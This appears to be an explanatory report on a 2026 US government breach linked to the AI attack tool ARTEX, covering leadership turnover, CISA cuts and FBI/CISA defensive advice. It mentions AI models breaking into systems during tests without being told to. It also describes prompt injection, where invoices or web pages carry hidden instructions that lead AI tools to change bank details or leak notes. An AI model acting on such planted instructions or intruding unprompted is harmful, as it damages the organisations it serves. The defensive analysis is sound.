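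Officials gave conflicting accounts of Cairncross's departure. *Trump replaces cyber chief after week of Tech Chaos* (Hanson, 2026) reports, citing Axios, that two sources called it amicable. Two White House officials said instead that Trump's new chief of staff, Stephen Miller, had pushed Cairncross out, and one of them said Cairncross lacked strong cybersecurity credentials. On 20 November Trump confirmed the firing and told reporters, "I didn't think he was good enough," according to The Yeshiva World's *CYBER SHAKEUP* (2026).

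Cairncross had been an executive at the Republican National Committee and had no formal cybersecurity experience when Trump nominated him (Sabin, 2026, *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment*), so his weak credentials do not explain the timing of his replacement. The outages are a more likely trigger. Two of Axios's sources also said the White House wanted time to get a successor confirmed before Democrats take control of the Senate in January.

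None of these reasons involves a break-in. Fox News's sources said the analysis system was breached the same week, so the White House may already have known about it, but nobody has said the breach influenced the decision.

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, took over as acting director for a few days. On 22 November Axios reported that Clayton would replace her. *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) cites a White House official who said strong support for Davies had persuaded Trump to nominate her for the permanent post. *Kirsten Davies to become national cyber director nominee* (Starks, 2026) explains that a nominee cannot also serve as acting director, so Davies became a senior adviser in the office.

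Whether Cairncross quit or was fired could matter legally. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act lets a president fill a post temporarily when its holder dies, resigns or is otherwise unable to serve, and lawyers disagree about whether a firing counts. If the act applies, an acting official can normally serve for 210 days from the vacancy, until mid-June 2027, and for longer while a nomination is before the Senate.

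### The case for and against Clayton's three jobs

Clayton was the US attorney for the Southern District of New York when Trump picked him to run ODNI, according to CBS News' *Trump nominating prosecutor Jay Clayton to be next director of national intelligence* (2026). He took over in August, becoming the third person to lead ODNI in the months before the breach. Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, had been acting director since Tulsi Gabbard left in June. Trump then also made Clayton his AI czar, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates the government's approach to AI.

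The administration argues that the jobs overlap. A White House official told Isenstadt and Curi that Clayton already worked with the cyber director's office, the National Security Council and the NSA through his AI role. A senior official told Sabin that Clayton intends to stay only until the Senate confirms Davies. There is also a practical argument for combining the jobs. Intelligence about a hacking group is most useful when it quickly reaches the people defending networks, and someone who leads both intelligence and network defense can settle disputes between them.

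Critics worry about concentrated power and constant turnover. A former CISA official suggested to Sabin that the change could give Clayton more influence over federal cybersecurity decisions and concentrate authority in the White House. A former senior cyber official said the country has "no cyber leadership team in place". Both spoke anonymously, before news of the breach broke.

This breach adds a conflict of interest, because Clayton would have to ask his own office, ODNI, how the hackers got in and whether it had ignored warnings. A cyber director from outside the intelligence agencies could press ODNI for answers without that conflict. Davies is not fully independent either, because she oversaw cybersecurity at the Pentagon, which includes NGA. Neither is known to have done anything improper, but an outside review would be more credible than one either of them directed.

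The two jobs can also conflict. Intelligence agencies sometimes keep a software flaw secret to use it against foreign targets, while defenders want the manufacturer to fix it. Intelligence agencies may also want to watch a hacker's server quietly when other agencies need its address to check their own records. Separate officials can each argue their side to the president, who may never hear the disagreement if one person holds both posts.

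This arrangement would probably do little harm if it lasted only a few weeks, especially with Davies already in the office, but it will matter more the longer it lasts. The White House may not get her confirmed before January, and after that she will need Democratic votes.

### What Clayton said on 22 November

Clayton appeared on three Sunday news programmes on 22 November to calm public fears about the outages. On CNN he told Americans to expect more "glitches, gaps, interruptions in service" as organisations modernise their systems. On Fox News he acknowledged that AI was giving malicious actors more powerful tools.

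Asked on ABC about the FBI's crime database, he said that cyber incidents had long been part of American life and that the FBI was "dealing with it in the ordinary course", according to The Straits Times. He would not go into detail.

Those remarks were about the FBI, and he made them two days before the New York Times reported the breach of the analysis system, so they are not his assessment of that breach. The agencies may have discovered it by then, and as head of ODNI he would have been among the first to hear, but no source has said what he knew that morning.

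The argument is only partly convincing as a general defence. Such incidents are common, and a government that treated each one as a crisis would exhaust its staff. But a routine procedure can still fail, and the frequency of such incidents does not show how much damage a particular one did.

Clayton handled an earlier serious breach as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In September 2017, he announced that hackers had entered the agency's company filing system in 2016, before he took office. The SEC first said it did not believe they had reached personal information, but twelve days later it disclosed that they had seen the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of two people. Clayton was more open about that breach than the intelligence agencies have been so far about this one, although the SEC's correction is another reason to treat early assurances about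 the analysis system as provisional.

### CISA's staff, budget and leadership

Representative Bennie Thompson is the top Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee and is likely to chair it from January. After the New York Times reported on 4 December that officials suspected China, he described the news as "a call to action" and urged the administration to rebuild CISA, according to the Reuters story on AsiaOne.

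*Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that nearly 1,000 CISA employees, almost a third of the workforce, have resigned or lost their jobs since Trump returned to office. *DHS budget request would cut CISA staff by 1000 positions* (Federal News Network, 2025) gives a starting point of about 3,732 funded positions, of which 1,000 would be only 27%. The figures are consistent if several hundred of those positions were already vacant, since agencies rarely fill every post they have money for.

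In its budget request for the 2027 financial year, the administration also asked Congress to cut CISA to 2,865 positions, according to AFCEA, an association for people who work in defence and intelligence technology. That is 867 fewer than in 2026.

| Measure | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Funded positions, May 2025 | About 3,732 | Federal News Network |
| Positions requested for 2026 | 2,649 | Federal News Network |
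| Employees who have left since January 2025 | Nearly 1,000 | Greig |
| Positions requested for 2027 | 2,865 | AFCEA |
| Candidates in hiring or clearance, November 2026 | About 400 | Sabin |
| Further hires planned | At least 600 | Sabin |

The hiring plans would give CISA more employees than the budget request covers. If the nearly 1,000 people CISA lost were almost a third of its staff, it now has a little over 2,000 employees. Hiring another 1,000 would bring it back to just over 3,000, more than the 2,865 positions in the request. Either the administration expects many more people to leave or it will have to ask for more money. New recruits also need security clearances and time to learn the job, so most of them could not have helped in November even if CISA had started hiring in the summer.

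Estimates of the proposed cut to CISA's 2027 budget vary. AFCEA puts the request at $2.49 billion, a net reduction of more than $385 million. SC Media's *CISA to get significant budget cuts under Trump's fiscal 2027 budget* reports cuts of both $707 million and $361 million, taken from different official documents. The documents probably measure the cut from different starting points because Congress had not settled the department's 2026 budget when officials prepared the request. These cuts are only proposals. The previous year, the White House sought to cut $490 million from a budget of about $3 billion, and Congress reduced the cut to between $130 million and $300 million, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

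Much of the proposed reduction would fall outside network defence. Of the 867 positions, Cybersecurity Dive lists 223 in chemical-plant inspection, 63 in bombing prevention and school safety, and 14 in election security, about 35% in total. Past departures may have done more harm, because an agency cannot choose whom it loses to buyouts. Among those who left, Greig mentions David Stern, the driving force behind a programme that warned organisations about ransomware.

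CISA has also lacked a Senate-confirmed director since January 2025, and Nick Andersen is the acting director. Trump's nominee, Michael LoSapio, is chief information security officer at the data company Palantir. At his hearing on 19 November, he gave only general answers about how he would restore the agency, according to Geller (2026), in *Trump's CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*. He also refused to say who won the 2020 presidential election. Matishak (2026) reports in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* that Senators Thom Tillis, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, then announced holds on his nomination. The holds will probably delay a vote until next year. CISA says it fully supports LoSapio.

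### Whether the cuts contributed to the breach

Nobody has published evidence that vacancies or cancelled services let the hackers in, and Thompson did not blame a particular one in the remarks Reuters quoted. No source has described CISA as responsible for protecting the analysis system.

CISA could still have helped indirectly. It gathers signs of attack from across the government and passes on warnings, and a larger staff might have noticed ARTEX in one civilian agency early enough to alert the others. But the FBI and Microsoft had already published detailed warnings, so a larger staff would have helped only if it had found something they had missed.

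The argument is stronger for the Agriculture Department and FinCEN, because their ordinary systems fall within CISA's remit. With fewer specialists, CISA could take longer to search those systems for intruders and provide less help with repairs, but neither agency has reported having to wait for help.

Cuts inside the intelligence agencies are a more promising line of inquiry for the analysis system. In August 2025 Gabbard announced plans to shrink ODNI by more than 40% and scale back its Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center, which combined intelligence on hackers from several agencies. If people who monitored or maintained the analysis system left and nobody replaced them, that would link staffing to the breach far more directly than anything at CISA, but there is no public evidence of this either.

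Hackers also succeeded when CISA was growing. In 2020, Russian intelligence broke into the networks of at least nine federal agencies, most of them through a tampered update to SolarWinds network software. A private security company discovered the campaign. Staffing may affect how often such attacks succeed and how long they last, but one breach is not enough to measure the effect.

In August, Thompson and other Democrats asked the GAO to examine how the cuts had affected CISA. They conceded in their letter that little was known about the effects. A useful audit would compare how long CISA took to help victims before and after the departures, and check which services it had stopped. For the analysis system, investigators would need the agencies' records of who was responsible for its security, which repairs were overdue and whether anyone had asked for more staff.

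### What Congress is doing

Press reports mention no public inquiry devoted to the breach. The House and Senate intelligence committees would be the natural bodies to hold one, but they often work in private, so lawmakers may have asked questions about the breach without holding a public hearing.

A House Oversight hearing on 2 December dealt mainly with a different problem, break-ins that AI companies' own models carried out during tests. According to Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, Democrats promised investigations and new rules, while Republicans wanted regulators to use existing laws first. Part of the dispute concerned the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which requires an intent to enter a computer without permission. That intent is hard to prove when an agent breaks in without being told to. The law has no such gap for a hacker who points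 ARTEX at a victim, but the hacker is difficult to find and arrest.

Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have outlined a bill called the SAFE AI Act. Under it, AI companies would have to make their safety frameworks public and follow them, or face civil penalties. The bill might limit what hackers can do with American models, but it would do much less about ARTEX installations that run on Chinese models, which anyone can download.

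Measures aimed at federal defences are more relevant to the problem. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, told the same hearing that Congress needed to "shore up our institutions" (Leiserson (2026), in *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*). A bill that Thompson and two other Democrats introduced in September would require CISA to assess whether it has enough people with the right skills, including for hunting intruders and securing federal systems (Starks (2026), in *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce*). The bill itself would not fund new staff, and the review would not cover the security teams at the CIA or ODNI.

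The nearest deadline is 11 December, when Homeland Security's temporary funding and a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats both expire, according to *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026). The law protects companies from some lawsuits when they share signs of an attack with the government or one another. Both parties and industry want to renew it, but Senator Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the Senate's homeland security committee until January, has been the main obstacle. If the law lapses, company lawyers may advise against sharing the network addresses and file names that agencies need to recognise the next ARTEX attack.

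## What defenders were told to change

The FBI and CISA published three sets of advice on AI-assisted attacks between 13 November and 5 December. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) agrees with the UK's NCSC that tools like ARTEX mainly make familiar attacks faster and more numerous. Most of the advice is therefore old, but CISA considers the same protections more urgent, according to Geller's *CISA shares advice for repelling agentic AI–fueled cyberattacks* (2026).

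| Document | Subject | Notable advice |
|---|---|---|
| FBI alert, 13 November | ARTEX | Check sign-ins by software separately, preserve evidence, report unexplained use of LLMs |
| CISA alert, 30 November | ARTEX and similar tools | Rehearse containment, protect logs, add safeguards to systems that must stay online |
| FBI notice, 5 December | AI-driven attacks in general | Contain intruders automatically, repair faults on the path to sensitive data, replace permanent machine credentials |

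### A wider warning

CISA named Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI alongside ARTEX. On 5 December the FBI called ARTEX "one example of a broader shift" towards largely automated attacks. A company that searches its records only for ARTEX could miss an intruder who uses another tool. Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, mentions an Amazon report that Chinese hackers had used Cairn to break into several Asian universities, apparently through a previously unknown flaw.

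The FBI also added law enforcement to its list of sectors under attack. Its own crime database had reportedly been attacked 16 days earlier. However, the FBI did not name any agency or culprit, or announce any arrests (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

CISA said the "numerous incidents" in its alert took place at state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations as well as federal agencies. A spokesperson would not tell Greig how many federal agencies were affected. CISA also did not say how many of the attackers got in, or how many used ARTEX rather than one of the other tools.

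On 30 November the FBI began Countershift, a 90-day campaign on containing intrusions without interrupting essential services. Otto (2026) wrote in *FBI's Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers' use of AI tools* that breaches at the CIA, the Treasury and the College Board, which runs university entrance exams, had all "been linked" to ARTEX. He did not say who had linked the Treasury breach to the tool, and a week earlier he had written that it was unclear whether the FinCEN and CIA incidents were related. His report is therefore weak evidence that the FinCEN hackers used ARTEX.

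### Closing the ways in

An ARTEX attack starts with a survey of what the target exposes to the internet. The FBI wants organisations to list all of it, including supplier portals, servers behind mobile apps and services that individual departments set up themselves, then remove whatever does not need to be online. It also wants them to restrict administration pages to trusted networks, so that an agent cannot reach them to guess passwords.

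Todd's *FBI ARTEX Alert* quotes Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck, who recommends that every internet-facing application have a named owner so that someone is responsible for fixing it. Hogue-Spears also points out that patches only repair software an organisation has bought, so no supplier will send a fix for a password that the organisation's own programmers left in a web page.

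The FBI advises security teams to start with the flaws that lie on a path to critical systems or sensitive data, because AI agents are good at combining minor flaws. This advice is less conventional, since teams often rank flaws by a severity score from 0 to 10, which describes how dangerous a flaw is in general.

Suppose a company has three faults. A demonstration server that connects to nothing else has a flaw scored 9.8. A supplier portal has a flaw, scored 5.4, that exposes a stored password. The third, which the team rates at 4.3, is a setting that lets this password open the customer database. A team that repairs the highest-scored faults first would start with the demonstration server and leave the database open. Repairing either of the other two would block this route to the database.

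This is harder than looking up a severity score, because the team has to know the path exists, and many organisations have no accurate record of which credentials give access to which systems.

### Credentials for software

Programs sign in to one another with their own credentials, which often never expire. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX to search GitHub for applications' secrets. An agent with such a secret can sign in as the application and do whatever the application is allowed to do.

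The FBI recommends replacing permanent machine credentials with short-lived tokens that permit only a specific task. If a developer accidentally publishes a token that lasts an hour, it will probably have expired before an agent finds it. Short expiry times protect less against an intruder who controls the machine that requests the tokens, since the intruder can request another. Narrow permissions still help in that case. A backup service has to read and restore customers' files, but it seldom needs to change other applications' credentials. Agents changed such credentials to secure a way back into some ConnectWise customers' systems.

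The November alert also covered how to find intruders who sign in this way. Microsoft's identity service records sign-ins by applications in a separate log, so a team that watches only human users can miss them. According to Todd, the FBI told organisations to review that log and search it by an application's ID rather than its display name. It advised against deleting a compromised application as a first response, because this can destroy evidence.

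According to ThreatRoundup, the FBI and CISA recommended limiting how many requests a sensitive service will accept, which hinders the last stage of an attack, the theft of data. If each account could retrieve only 100 records an hour, one account would need 670 hours, or about 28 days, to copy the details of 67,000 people, the number affected in South Korea. An attacker with 50 stolen accounts would need less than 14 hours, so the limit mainly gives defenders time to notice the theft.

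### Three hours against four

The FBI's most consequential recommendation is to have software revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected machines automatically, with staff reviewing the decision afterwards. Suppose an agent signs in with a stolen credential, and 20 minutes later its burst of requests sets off an alert. The 20 minutes is invented, but the three hours the agent would take to gain privileged access comes from real cases.

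| Time since first sign-in | If staff have to act | If software acts first |
|---|---|---|
| 0:20 | The alert joins a queue | The alert triggers a rule |
| 0:25 | The alert is still in the queue | The rule revokes the credential and isolates the machine |
| 1:20 | An analyst opens the alert | An analyst checks whether the rule was right |
| 2:30 | The analyst confirms the theft and asks permission to act | Staff look for other traces |
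| 3:00 | The intruder gains privileged access | The intruder has already lost access |
| 4:00 | Permission arrives and staff revoke the credential | Staff restore normal service |

The staff in the middle column are only an hour late, but in that hour an intruder can create new accounts and add back doors like those in the ConnectWise case, and finding them all could take weeks.

The automatic rule acts with more than two and a half hours to spare. Some of that margin is necessary because revoking a credential stops new sign-ins but often leaves existing tokens working for about another hour, so the intruder might keep some access until 1:25.

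Organisations can also speed up their response without fully automating it. The analyst had confirmed the theft by 2:30 and spent the next 90 minutes waiting for permission to act. CISA recommends that organisations designate people who can carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions". With that authority, the analyst could have cut off the intruder half an hour before the agent gained privileged access. Hogue-Spears suggests that organisations find out whether their approval process takes longer than the attack.

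Defenders could easily lose that half-hour in a busy month. Greig writes that companies that help hacking victims told Reuters they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier. More alerts mean longer queues, which strengthens the case for the automatic rule.

Neither approach helps if the alert comes too late. An agent that has a valid credential, moves slowly and requests what the real application normally requests might not set off an alert in the first three hours, in which case a five-minute response would come after the damage was done.

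### The cost of false alarms

Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, is more cautious about automation. He argued in September that a failed attack has few consequences for the attacker, whereas defenders act on live systems (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). A hasty firewall rule can cause the disruption it was supposed to prevent. Chismon therefore thinks that a human must weigh each action and answer for it, and that defenders cannot yet rely on AI agents.

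He was mainly writing about AI systems that choose their own actions, while the FBI wants a few actions that staff have configured in advance. But a fixed rule can also shut out the wrong person, and real intrusions are so rare that most of the people it shuts out will be innocent.

Suppose an organisation has 5,000 accounts, and its monitoring software wrongly flags and automatically locks 0.1% of them each day. That is five false alarms a day, or 1,825 a year. If the organisation suffers one real intrusion a year, fewer than one lockout in 1,800 stops a hacker. If each false alarm takes away half an hour of work, the total is about 910 hours a year, which a large organisation might accept in order to stop one serious breach.

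But some false alarms do much more damage than average. If one in a hundred locks an account that runs payroll or a hospital's records, the rule will cause about 18 serious outages a year. The organisation would do better to let the rule lock ordinary accounts at once and have a person on call decide within minutes whether to lock critical ones.

The five criteria in the NCSC's framework for judging such choices are an action's reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Ending one employee's session does well on all five because it affects one person, who can sign in again, while shutting down a payment system does badly on most.

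Automatic lockouts helped defeat Storm-0940's password spraying in October. But they can also keep out an account's owner, and a hacker who only wants to cause disruption could trigger them on purpose.

### Internal AI tools and constant testing

Organisations increasingly use AI tools to read emails, invoices and customer complaints. Like ARTEX, these tools are vulnerable to prompt injection. For example, an invoice might contain invisible instructions to change a supplier's bank details. The FBI wants organisations to design these tools so that they cannot make payments, alter records or change settings without human approval.

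This rule stops a malicious message from leading to a harmful action, provided the human checks. Someone who approves 200 routine changes a day may stop reading them. The rule also doesn't cover what a tool can reveal. An AI assistant could read a hostile web page and then send an analyst's notes to an outside address without making a payment or changing a record. Separate guidance on AI agents from CISA and its partners covers this gap better because it advises against giving agents broad access to sensitive data.

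The FBI's last main recommendation is automated testing. Many organisations hire penetration testers once a year, which the FBI says measures only how well they resist attacks at human speed. If a new fault is equally likely to appear on any day, an annual test that catches everything will find it after six months on average, and a weekly one after three and a half days. Weekly testing therefore gives an attacker's agents less time to find the fault first. But a team that already has 300 unrepaired faults may gain little from a weekly list of more. Automated tests can also crash fragile systems, so an organisation has to decide which systems to exclude.

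### Traces that change

*FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI published 102 network addresses with its December notice. The FBI told organisations to investigate each one before blocking it.

Such a list can help an organisation discover a past intrusion, but it is poor protection against the next one because providers reassign addresses and hackers can alter ARTEX's other traces. CISA found a similar problem in 2024 after its specialists attacked an organisation to test its defences. The organisation's focus on "known-bad" signs had made other methods harder to detect, and bureaucracy had slowed its defenders.

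CISA's new alert places more emphasis on behavioural signs of an attack, such as sudden bursts of activity, disabled security software and unusual outgoing traffic. These are harder for attackers to fake or avoid, at least until they have stealthier tools.

### A system that has to stay online

CISA recognises that some systems must stay connected to the internet, and recommends "compensating controls" for them, which are other safeguards that make up for the exposure. The analysis system is an obvious candidate for these controls, since it would be useless without access to public material.

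Analysts have to read foreign websites, but people abroad have no reason to reach the analysts' login page. One set of machines could collect material from the internet and pass it inwards, while search records and notes stay on another set that the collecting machines cannot read. An intruder who took over a collecting machine would then find mostly public documents. The agencies could also delete old search records so that a single break-in would reveal fewer years of analysts' interests, though they may need to keep some for audits.

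Other parts of the advice would work less well. CISA recommends looking for outgoing traffic that differs from a system's normal behaviour, but an OSINT system normally contacts thousands of unfamiliar websites a day, so an attacker could send out stolen files unnoticed. An AI tool that summarises foreign news has to read untrusted material all day. Requiring human approval would stop it from changing records on its own but would not protect the data it can access.

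No source has reported which of these safeguards the analysis system had. The advice of 30 November and 5 December came after the breach, so it would be unfair to fault the agencies for not following it. But restricting access, dividing networks and protecting logs were standard recommendations long before ARTEX existed.
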